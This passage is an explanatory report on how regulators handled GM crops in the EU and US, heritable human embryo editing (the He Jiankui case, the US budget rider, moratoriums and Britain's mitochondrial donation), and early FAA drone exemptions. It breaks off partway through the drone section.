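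When a committee of member states deadlocks, the proposal goes to an appeal committee, also of member states. If that deadlocks too, the decision returns to the Commission. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* explains that the Commission must then follow EFSA's advice and approve. A government that thought a crop safe but feared its voters could abstain and let the Commission take the blame.

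Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission president in 2014, objected to this arrangement. In 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions when counting votes in the appeal committee, but the proposal never became law. It would not have settled the case of maize 1507, because without the abstainers the opponents represented only about 61 per cent of the remaining population (47.27 ÷ 77.72).

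### Maize 1507

The American companies Pioneer and Dow applied to sell 1507 for cultivation in 2001. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 6 October 2016* records most of what followed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The companies apply through Spain |
| July 2003 | Spain submits a favourable assessment; other governments object |
| March 2005 | EFSA finds harm unlikely if growers take suitable precautions |
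| February 2009 | Committee vote: deadlock |
| September 2013 | An EU court rules that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act |
| February 2014 | Ministers' vote: deadlock |
| July 2016 | The Commission restarts the procedure |
| January and March 2017 | Committee and appeal votes: deadlock |

When ministers voted in 2014 on authorising 1507 maize, nineteen states opposed it and five supported it. The Council, where national governments meet, then announced that it was up to the Commission to authorise the maize (3tres3, *European Union*, 2014). The Commission did not do so then, and the votes in 2017 did not lead to authorisation either. At the end of 2025, twenty-four years after the application, European farmers still could not plant the maize.

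EFSA updated its opinion six times between 2005 and 2015 and reached the same overall conclusion each time, but some scientific uncertainty remained. Pollen from Bt maize can drift onto plants that caterpillars eat, including the caterpillars of protected butterflies. EFSA gave the Commission several exposure scenarios, two example levels of acceptable mortality and four levels of sensitivity. The Commission chose the stricter mortality level, assumed a butterfly five times as sensitive as any species yet tested, and calculated that growers should leave 20 metres between the maize and protected habitats. The European Parliament called the distance arbitrary and said EFSA had recommended 30 metres. Experts could model how many caterpillars would die at each distance, but the choice of distance also depended on how many deaths were considered acceptable.

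A regulator can settle a dispute over ten metres of field margin, and revise the decision if butterflies suffer. But the voting procedure gave governments no way to settle it, because they could only vote for or against the whole permission, or abstain.

### Growing and importing

The same approval process has produced the opposite result for imports. In September and October 2017, a few months after the deadlock over growing 1507, governments deadlocked twice over renewing permission to import it as food and feed. This time the European Commission went ahead anyway and defended doing so against the Parliament's objections. The process still works this way. Corteva, Pioneer's successor, applied in January 2023 to import a maize called DP51291. The Commission gave permission less than three years later, on 22 September 2025, according to ISAAA's *EU Authorizes Use of GM Maize DP51291 for Food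 and Feed* (2025). In December 2025 the Commission authorised the import of another maize and renewed permissions for three older crops.

The European Parliament has complained about this repeatedly. In a 2025 resolution against one such authorisation, it counted 36 previous objections, none of which bound the Commission.

The votes and EFSA's advice are much the same for imports and cultivation, so the difference in outcome comes from the consequences of refusal. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of which comes from countries that grow GM varieties. Blocking those imports would raise feed prices within weeks, while blocking cultivation denies European farmers a product most of them have never used. Shoppers also see little of the trade, because animals eat most of the imported GM crops and EU law doesn't require labels on the resulting meat, milk and eggs.

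Europe's procedure therefore could produce decisions over the objections of most governments. For cultivation, the Commission chose not to use it that way.

### Why the politics diverged

GM soya reached Europe at a bad time for the seed companies. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") had probably killed people who ate infected beef. The first big American harvest of GM soya arrived in European ports that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the scandal had made people distrust food regulators, who were now telling them that GM food was safe.

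European shoppers did not reject GM food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and priced it below ordinary purée, and it sold well for a time. Then campaigning and newspaper coverage intensified. The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most large British supermarkets followed in 1999, as did manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé. The purée also disappeared from sale. Retailers lost little by withdrawing GM products, since they could buy non-GM ingredients elsewhere, and they risked becoming campaign targets if they kept selling them.

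The tomato purée was unusual because it offered shoppers a benefit they could notice. Most early GM crops made farming easier or cheaper and made money for seed firms, but any saving for consumers was too small to notice. From the late 1990s, EU rules required labels on foods with GM ingredients, so European shoppers could avoid a risk, however small, without giving up any obvious benefit. American shoppers mostly had no such choice, because the United States did not require disclosure until 2022. European campaigners argued that Americans accepted GM food partly because they did not know they were eating it.

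Scholars disagree about how much weight to give these causes. David Vogel, in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), emphasises public pressure. He argues that European voters and politicians became more demanding about many risks after about 1990, while Americans became less so, and that regulatory failures such as the handling of BSE contributed to the change. This explains the timing well, but it explains less well why Europe kept importing GM feed.

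Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued in *Why Are US and EU Policies Toward GMOs So Different?* (2003) that the available GM crops suited American farms better than European ones, so European farmers could gain more from restrictions that kept out competitors' produce than from access to the seed. In 2009, Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman made the related argument that Europe's chemical companies stood to lose pesticide sales to crops that needed less spraying. But some of those companies were developing GM seed themselves, and the French maize growers' association fought in court for the right to plant MON810, a GM maize. A protectionist policy would also have restricted imports first.

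Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, in *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), give more weight to institutions. American agencies made their main decisions before the crops were controversial, and farmers and exporters soon had a stake in defending them. The EU was still deciding when the controversy began, and its many veto points made any later change difficult. The 2017 vote illustrates this, as does MON810, which was approved before the moratorium and has remained authorised under its original permission ever since.

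Public distrust seems to best explain why Europe stopped in 1998, while institutions better explain why the halt lasted so long. Public opinion had softened well before the rules did. In a 2019 EU survey, only 27 per cent of people chose GM ingredients as one of their main worries about food, fewer than chose antibiotics, pesticides or additives. Farmers still had practical reasons to hesitate. The USDA, quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), cites poor marketing prospects and the threat that activists would destroy crops, though it also blames "fear mongering" and represents American exporters.

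### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

The 2001 directive exempted plants made by mutagenesis, which at the time mostly meant using radiation or chemicals. When gene editing arrived, companies hoped the exemption would cover it, since editing also produces mutations. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups argued in a French court that it should not, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

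The court ruled on 25 July 2018 that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Breeders could therefore irradiate seeds, cause thousands of unknown mutations and sell the result as an ordinary plant, while a plant with a single chosen mutation needed full GMO approval. The judges had legal grounds for this, since the legislators of 2001 had exempted older methods because people had used them safely for decades, and gene editing had no such history.

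The ruling was also hard to enforce. No laboratory test can tell an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA, so inspectors could not check whether an imported cargo complied. In 2021 the Commission concluded in a study that the GMO law was unfit for some of these plants, and in July 2023 it proposed a separate law.

That proposal then also needed a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. On 21 April 2026, 18 governments representing 66.59 per cent voted for it, according to Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of GM crops. Six voted against, and Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria abstained, which has the same effect as opposing in a vote on legislation. The proposal would have failed if it had lost one supporter the size of Portugal, which has about 2.4 per cent of the population. The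 Parliament approved the Council's text without amendment on 17 June.

### The 2026 regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) calls its two categories of gene-edited plants NGT-1 and NGT-2, where NGT stands for "new genomic technique". A plant qualifies for NGT-1, the lighter category, if breeders could in principle have produced it conventionally. The regulation turns that idea into a checklist:

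- Targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides at a time, or delete any number.
- It may make at most three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence.
- Cisgenesis may add or substitute unbroken stretches of DNA from the breeders' gene pool (the species itself and others that can cross with it). It may also flip or move the plant's own DNA. It may not disrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in that pool.
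- The plant may have no more than 20 changes per copy of its basic chromosome set.
- Developers may not have intended to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

Maize has two copies of its basic chromosome set, so its limit is 40 changes. Bread wheat has six copies and a limit of 120. A maize plant can pass if gene editing has deleted a 3,000-nucleotide gene, but it fails if it has 25 inserted nucleotides of a sequence unknown in the gene pool. MON810 isn't eligible for the test because its insecticide gene comes from a bacterium.

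The last condition, on herbicide tolerance, does not distinguish these plants from conventionally bred ones, since conventional breeding has also produced herbicide-tolerant crops. The Parliament asked for it, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. The regulation gives the spread of resistant weeds and harm to pollinators as reasons. A plant with one altered nucleotide is therefore classed as NGT-2 if the change is meant to make it tolerate herbicide. The numerical limits are also disputed. France's food safety agency argued in 2023 that the Commission's proposed criteria lacked a scientific justification, and EFSA replied the next year that they were sound. Austria's government objected more broadly to dropping risk assessment for NGT-1 plants, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques* reported.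 This objection has some force, because the number of altered nucleotides is a poor guide to what a plant will do in a field. But the same is true of conventionally bred plants, which the EU does not put through GMO risk assessment.

For a product going straight to market, EFSA has 30 working days to check the plant against the list, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare its decision. Governments give only an advisory opinion, so a deadlock like the one over 1507 can't stop an NGT-1 plant. This may be the regulation's most important change, and it was possible because the legislators defined the check as technical, with no judgement about acceptable risk. NGT-2 plants stay under the old procedure, and governments may ban their cultivation in their own countries.

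Bags of NGT-1 seed must carry a label, and a public database will list the varieties. Food made from NGT-1 plants doesn't need a GMO label, but food made from NGT-2 plants does. Organic farmers may use neither kind, but they will not lose their organic status over accidental traces of NGT-1 plants.

Patents were one of the hardest subjects in the negotiations. Small breeders normally use each other's varieties freely to develop new ones, and they fear that patents on edited traits will prevent this. The regulation requires applicants to disclose the relevant patents they know of. Applicants who hold patents must also state whether they will license them on fair terms, but they may say no, and nobody verifies the information. The Commission must assess the effects of patenting one year after the first products reach the market. Legislators rejected late amendments that would have restricted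 the patents themselves, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026).

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply two years later. The European Commission needs that time to write the detailed requirements for applications. The Commission may adjust the equivalence criteria as science advances, if it publishes a report that justifies the change. The 2001 directive had no comparable way to move a class of plants out of the GMO system. Edited animals and microorganisms stay under the old law. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) singles out this limitation.

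### An American reversal

The United States, by contrast, loosened its rules, at least for a while. In May 2020 USDA replaced its plant-pest test with the SECURE rule, which exempted plants with certain single changes that conventional breeding could also produce. These included a deletion of any size, the replacement of one nucleotide pair, and the addition of a gene from the plant's own gene pool. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified.

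Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California cancelled the rule because USDA had not adequately justified the exemptions. The department returned to its older regulations, and companies that had planned around the exemption faced the plant-pest test again. Because USDA had loosened its regulations without a vote in Congress, one judge could undo the change. Europe took nearly eight years after the 2018 ruling to produce its new law, but opponents will find legislation harder to overturn.

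### What approval costs

Both reforms were meant to spare developers the expense of approval. The most quoted estimates of that expense come from surveys commissioned by CropLife International, the trade association of the large pesticide and seed companies. The consultancy Phillips McDougall reported in 2011 that a new GM trait cost $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation, and took about 13 years to bring to market. AgbioInvestor repeated the survey in 2022 and found that a trait cost $115 million, including about $43 million for regulation, and took 16.5 years.

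The companies supplied these figures and stood to gain from lighter rules. The surveys also covered traits for worldwide sale, which need approval in many countries, so the totals do not measure the cost of meeting any one government's requirements. In a narrower academic study in 2007, also based on company data, Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, Julian Alston and Kent Bradford estimated a much lower regulatory compliance cost of about $6 million to $15 million for a herbicide-tolerant or insect-resistant maize.

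Even at the lower end of the range, approval costs affect what companies develop. Suppose a firm earns $5 a hectare from a new trait each year. To recover $10 million in approval costs, it needs two million hectares planted for one year, or 200,000 hectares for ten. American soya covers more than 30 million hectares, so the cost hardly matters for that crop. For a lettuce grown on 20,000 hectares, the firm would need a century to recover the cost. High approval costs therefore favour large companies and the biggest crops. Small breeders of minor crops have the most to gain from an NGT-1 exemption, provided they can get licences for the patents.

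## Why has heritable human genome editing stayed closed to clinics?

A fertility clinic has only a handful of embryos from each couple, so it cannot discard badly edited ones as freely as a plant developer discards seedlings. It also cannot fully check the embryo it transfers to the womb, and the child may pass a mistake on to later generations. No regulator is known to have authorised a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Most countries with a rule on the subject forbid it, so clinics would need changes in the law as well as better technology.

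### Body cells and embryos

Doctors already edit patients' DNA. For Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment the FDA approved in 2023, technicians remove a patient's blood-forming stem cells, edit them with CRISPR and return them. Such treatments change *somatic* cells, meaning body cells other than eggs, sperm and their precursors, so the patient's children do not inherit the edit. They may still inherit the disease, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* reports, because the patient's eggs or sperm carry the original mutation.

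Somatic editing is difficult partly because the editing tool has to reach many cells. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* puts the cost of gene therapies at millions of dollars per patient. It also describes the 2022 death of a 27-year-old man whose immune system reacted to the virus that carried his treatment. A newly fertilised egg needs only one injection, which might cost a few thousand dollars, and a successful edit would reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm.

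A failed edit can spread just as widely. CRISPR sometimes cuts stretches of DNA that resemble its target. Keith Joung, an early developer of the technique, found these *off-target* changes in many kinds of cell and then spent much of a decade designing more sensitive tests for them (Molteni, 2025, *At meeting on guardrails for gene editing of human embryos*).

Another risk is *mosaicism*, in which cells within one embryo carry different DNA. Researchers often inject the editor about a day after fertilisation, when the cell has already copied its chromosomes. The editor then has four copies of the gene to change instead of two, and if it misses one, the daughter cells will differ. Clinics cannot reliably detect this, because they can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful edit and the clinic takes five at random, the chance that all five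 look normal is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. In practice the sample is even less informative, because it comes from the outer layer that forms the placenta, not from the cells that form the fetus.

The embryo can also lose a chromosome, because standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and early human embryos are bad at repairing such breaks.

### What the embryo experiments found

In 2015 Puping Liang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported the first attempt to edit human embryos. They used 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies because two sperm had fertilised each egg. CRISPR had cut the target gene in 28 of the 54 surviving embryos they tested, and only four carried the intended replacement.

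Two years later, Hong Ma and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University injected CRISPR along with the sperm. They reported that 42 of 58 embryos lacked a mutation that causes heart disease, compared with about half of untreated embryos. Other scientists, including Dieter Egli of Columbia University, suspected that some embryos had lost the stretch of DNA that the test was looking for, rather than been repaired. When Egli's laboratory tested this possibility with a gene linked to blindness, it found in 2020 that CRISPR often removed a large part of a chromosome or all of it, according to Columbia University. This showed that embryos that appeared repaired could have such damage, though it did not prove that the Oregon embryos did.

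*Base editors* avoid the double cut by nicking one strand and chemically converting one DNA letter into another. In *Highly efficient base editing in human tripronuclear zygotes*, Zhou and colleagues (2017) changed a blood-protein gene in 8 of 19 embryos, though in some of those only 6 per cent of the DNA carried the change. *Human 8-cell embryos enable efficient induction of disease-preventive mutations without off-target effect* (2022) reports no off-target edits in stem cells grown from embryos edited at the eight-cell stage.

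The most detailed comparison so far is a preprint from Egli's group, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, June 2026). The group used both tools on the same sites: PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG, a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin.

| | Standard CRISPR | Base editor |
|---|---|---|
| Cells checked for broken chromosomes | 23 | 117 |
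| Breaks at the two target sites | 15 at PCSK9, 9 at HBG | None |
| Failed attempts to copy the target DNA, a sign of serious damage | 17 of 48 | 0 of 151 |
| Candidate off-target sites altered, HBG guide | 11 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The base editor caused far less chromosome damage, but it did not solve the other problems. The team collected single cells from nine embryos at the four-cell stage or later, and seven of the nine were mosaic. With the HBG guide, the editor changed one off-target site in about 37 per cent of DNA reads. With the PCSK9 guide, it changed one unintended site at a rate below 1 per cent, so careful choice of guides might avoid much of the off-target editing. Embryos also developed further when they received the editor as finished protein. About a third of those embryos reached later stages, while none of the 19 that received it as RNA instructions developed past the first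 few divisions.

Even with no large deletions in 124 samples at PCSK9, the true rate could be up to about 2.4 per cent (3 ÷ 124, a standard rough upper limit when the count is zero). When the study appeared in *Nature* on 9 September, the team reported that large deletions did occur, though much less often than with standard CRISPR. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* quotes Egli as saying that safe clinical use is "currently not possible". It also describes some embryos that were treated before the first cell division and carried the intended edit in every cell. Better timing may therefore reduce mosaicism, and the preprint suggests editing 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, before the cell copies its DNA.

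### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. People who have no working copy of the gene because they inherited a 32-letter deletion are highly resistant to infection.

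The twin girls did not need the treatment, because the couples' embryos did not have HIV and clinics can wash sperm to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. Neither twin received the natural CCR5 deletion. One had two altered copies of the gene, with changes nobody had studied in people, and the other kept one normal copy, so she probably gained little protection. The data also showed signs of mosaicism. Even a perfect edit would have reduced one risk while adding another, because people without working CCR5 seem more vulnerable to severe West Nile virus disease.

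He Jiankui's consent form described his project as AIDS vaccine development. Chinese authorities found that he had forged the ethics approval and arranged for other people to take the fathers' blood tests, because the rules barred men with HIV from this kind of fertility treatment. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The authorities also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born to another couple.

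The announcement came on the eve of an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. The organisers condemned the work as irresponsible but called for a "translational pathway", a set of scientific and ethical steps that could lead to proper trials. Some scientists thought this was the wrong response to a scandal, and their objections led to the call for a moratorium the following March.

### Laws outside the United States

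Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found relevant rules in 96 countries. None expressly permitted starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, and 75 prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions.

The oldest international prohibition is the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change descendants' genomes. The convention binds about 30 countries, but Germany and the United Kingdom never signed it. A Council of Europe committee reviewed the article in 2021 and decided that the conditions for amending it were not met.

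In Britain, the legal definition of a "permitted embryo" has the same effect. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended in 2008, makes it a crime to place any other kind of embryo in a woman, and an embryo with altered DNA does not qualify. Laboratories can still edit embryos under licence and keep them for up to 14 days. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) used base editing in this way to study NANOG, a gene essential to early development.

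China's health ministry had banned clinical use since 2003, but its rules carried weak penalties. After the He Jiankui case, legislators amended the criminal code. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited embryo in a person faces up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in the most serious.

South Africa's new research ethics guidelines in 2024 included conditions for heritable editing, among them a strong scientific justification and long-term follow-up, and some commentators concluded that the country had become the first to allow it. But guidelines cannot override a statute, and section 57 of the National Health Act forbids anyone to "manipulate any genetic material" of eggs, sperm or embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". Legal scholars disagree about whether the cloning phrase limits the whole ban, which would leave editing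 outside it, or only the ban's second half, which would make editing a crime. Wits University reported in November 2026 on a national dialogue that was still considering whether to allow the practice, so South Africa cannot be described as open to clinics.

### How a one-year clause became an American ban

The US Congress has never passed a standalone law against heritable editing. It relies on a *rider*, a clause attached to a bill with a different main purpose, here the annual budget for agriculture and the FDA. In *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017) trace the rider to the new editing tools and their first use in human embryos. They argue that Congress cut short a national debate, since the US academies had only just begun a major study.

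Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, wrote the clause, which became law when President Obama signed the budget on 18 December 2015. A supporter writing in Townhall (2015) welcomed it as a "pause". Cohen and Adashi (2016), in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*, noted that it would expire at the end of the fiscal year, in September 2016, unless Congress renewed it.

A company that wants to test a drug in people submits an application to the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden staff to review applications for embryo editing, trials might have started automatically. The current text of the restriction, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), therefore bars the FDA from acknowledging such an application and declares it "deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never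 begin.

Congress has put the rider in the budget for every fiscal year from 2016 to 2026. It came closest to dropping the rider in 2019, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) describes. Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the budget subcommittee, left it out of his draft in May, but the full committee restored it by voice vote less than two weeks later. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that the rider "amounted to a blanket denial" of applications whatever their merits, but she accepted it. Bishop did too, calling it a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy could act.

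The He Jiankui scandal was six months old, which made it a bad time to try to remove the clause. Scientific American reported that Aderholt warned of "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". Supporters of removal argued that the FDA would review applications as it does for other new therapies. But a member of Congress who led the removal would risk being blamed for designer babies, and few voters would notice if the clause was renewed.

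Budget procedure also favours renewing the rider. When Congress cannot agree on a budget in time, it passes a stopgap that funds agencies on earlier terms, which can carry a rider forward without a separate vote. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), for example, funded much of the government under the "authority and conditions" of the previous year's laws. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that in June 2026 the House passed a 2027 budget bill that again contains the rider. Congress then approved a stopgap running to 11 December, Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*.

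The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory work. A separate budget clause denies federal money to research that creates or destroys embryos, but Egli's team could use other funds. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains that the Czech institute's technology-transfer arm, and later an associated foundation, paid for the project. American scientists can therefore produce much of the early safety evidence, but the FDA cannot allow a trial based on it.

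### Conditions and moratoriums

The US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine, which advise the government, concluded in a February 2017 study that trials could be acceptable if couples had no reasonable alternative and the aim was to prevent a serious disease. Clinicians would have to replace a gene known to cause the disease with a version common in healthy people, and follow the children and later generations for many years. They did not say trials should start soon, but critics noticed that the Academies' position had moved from "not unless" these kinds of conditions were met to "perhaps, if" they were.

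In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier and the geneticist Eric Lander, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium in which governments would pledge not to allow clinical use for perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, judged the use justified and had broad agreement among its own people. The group did not ask for a treaty or a permanent ban.

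In 2020 a commission convened by the two US academies and Britain's Royal Society published more specific conditions. It said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably and check embryos for unwanted ones. It said the first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with no options, or very poor ones, for having an unaffected child genetically related to both of them. Couples with very poor options would qualify only if they could expect no more than a quarter of their embryos to be free of the disease and had already tried embryo testing without success. The commission also said clinicians should not edit embryos that did not carry the disease-causing combination of genes. Neither edit in Egli's study would meet the commission's conditions.

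The academies made permission depend on evidence, while the moratorium group required a waiting period and public agreement. Five years passed without governments adopting the moratorium or researchers meeting the academies' safety conditions. In May 2025 three organisations in gene and cell therapy, including the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium. They estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. Their members work mainly on somatic treatments, so they know the technology well, but they also have a commercial reason to fear a scandal involving embryos.

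Not all of these calls opposed laboratory work. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) supports at least a temporary moratorium on pregnancies from edited embryos but opposes banning research like Egli's.

### Britain's exception for mitochondrial disease

Britain has allowed one kind of heritable genetic change. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own 37 genes, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In *mitochondrial donation*, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg, remove its nuclear DNA and place it in a donor's fertilised egg from which they have removed the nuclear DNA. The child inherits about 20,000 genes from the parents and the mitochondrial genes mostly from the donor. The procedure was easier to defend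 because it does not edit a DNA sequence, and the government's working definition of genetic modification did not include it.

When Parliament tightened the rules on embryos in 2008, it let ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, subject to a vote. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), ran a public consultation in 2012, and a panel of scientists reviewed the safety evidence several times. The House of Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, but still had to approve each patient.

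In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven of the 22 women who had undergone the procedure had given birth to eight babies. All eight were developing normally, but three had detectable levels of their mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA, between 5 and 16 per cent of the total in blood. Doctors generally expect disease only at much higher levels. But the levels could change as the children grow, and the group is too small and too young to establish the long-term risks. The report came ten years after the vote, which shows that progress can be slow even when the law permits a procedure.

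The American rider blocks mitochondrial donation. FDA advisers had discussed the procedure in February 2014, and Spivak and colleagues argue that the rider undermined the agency's work on it. BuzzFeed News' *‘3-Parent Babies’ Could Eliminate Rare Diseases* observed that Congress acted in the same year that Britain approved the procedure. A recent STAT investigation found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients, so the American ban has moved some demand abroad.

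### How many couples need embryo editing?

Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can use *preimplantation genetic testing*. The clinic creates embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests a few cells from each and transfers one without the disease. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a recessive gene, on average three embryos in four will be unaffected. If one parent has one copy of a dominant disease gene, on average half will be unaffected.

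Testing cannot help when every embryo will inherit the disease, as when both parents have the same recessive condition. In a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders cited by Undark, researchers estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fall into this group, and they thought even that was probably too high. In their 2020 report, the academies estimated that the group includes perhaps 200 couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. IVF is often hardest to afford in the places with the most need.

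The group is larger if it includes couples who produce few embryos. With a dominant disease, the chance that every embryo is affected is one in four for a couple with two embryos and one in 64 for a couple with six. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the company Preventive, thinks editing could eventually spare some women repeated IVF cycles. But clinics would have to inject most embryos with editing tools before they could test them, which would expose healthy embryos to the risks of editing. The 2020 commission advised against this.

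### The companies

At least three American start-ups showed interest in embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, co-founded by the scientist Lucas Harrington, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Bootstrap Bio has made intelligence part of its pitch. Intelligence depends on upbringing and on many genes with small effects, and experts doubt that editing could raise it much. Manhattan Genomics promised to prevent thousands of diseases and campaigned to revise the rider. The company closed in March 2026 because of what co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict", and she started another company, Origin Genomics.

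Some companies have looked for ways around American law. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has discussed trials of gene editing in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin Genomics says it will operate only in the United States. Companies also face private restrictions. The Broad Institute licenses base editing and a related method but forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes.

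Amato said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The therapy societies' estimate was more than twice as long, and the mosaicism and deletions that Egli's group reported a year later make Amato's estimate look optimistic. After the preprint appeared, Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* described scientists' concern that Americans were becoming more accepting of enhancement.

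### Should there be a lawful path?

Supporters of a lawful path want the FDA to judge applications on their evidence, though it could still reject all of them for now. A trial under FDA supervision would also have to monitor the children, which an offshore clinic might not do. Embryo testing cannot help a couple who will pass a disease to every embryo. They could adopt or use donor eggs or sperm, but without editing they could not have an unaffected child genetically related to both of them.

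Opponents reply that this benefit is too small to justify the risk to children who cannot consent. Some also doubt that editing would stay limited to medical uses. They can point to Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, who told a 2025 meeting that heritable editing was "only for enhancement". He said that using it to cure disease offered little benefit because couples can test embryos. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, argues that parents might feel pressure to edit their children once others did. He thinks the rider has "held a line" and allowed time for a public decision.

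No responsible clinic offers embryo editing today because it has not been shown to be safe, and that would be true even without the rider Congress uses to stop the FDA from considering it. The rider would matter more if the evidence improved. British ministers could allow mitochondrial donation because Parliament had given them a limited power to do so, and the FDA has no comparable power. Congress could grant one without approving enhancement or even a first trial. It could let the agency consider embryo editing only for couples for whom embryo testing cannot work, and keep the ban for everyone else. Whether that limit would last is a political judgement, and Britain's experience with mitochondrial donation is only modest evidence that it could.

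## How did commercial drones get permission to fly?

In 2012 the US Congress gave the FAA limited power to make exceptions for small drones, much as the British Parliament had let ministers make an exception for mitochondrial disease. By 2016 the FAA had a general rule for commercial drone flights within the pilot's sight, but most flights out of sight still need individual permission. The FAA regulates both kinds of flight, and both often use the same drones, so comparing them helps show why flights out of sight were harder to permit.

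### The 2007 policy

In 2007 the rules for a drone depended on who was flying it and why. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) divided operators into three groups. Public bodies, most often the military, could apply for a certificate of authorisation. Hobbyists could follow a 1981 advisory on model aircraft, which told them to stay below 400 feet. Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for any other aircraft. The only kind the FAA was issuing for drones was experimental, and it had issued five. A company could use an experimental certificate to develop a drone or train a crew, but not to fly for payment.

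Some operators had been flying commercially under the model-aircraft advisory anyway. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA was responding to police forces and small manufacturers that were trying to put drones into service this way. Private pilots also wanted the loophole closed. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association had been pressing the agency to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace, according to its article *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007).

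In the same notice, the FAA announced a review of whether small, slow drones could fly without an airworthiness certificate if they stayed within the operator's sight. It adopted a similar rule nine years later.

### Exemptions by the thousand

The 2012 law told the FAA to integrate drones into American airspace, and its Section 333 let the government decide that particular small drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate, even before any general rule existed. The FAA granted the first exemptions on 25 September 2014, to six aerial photography and video companies backed by the film industry's trade association. AIN's *Unmanned Aircraft Exemption Requests Now Exceed 50* (2014) reported that the agency had received 57 requests by the following week.

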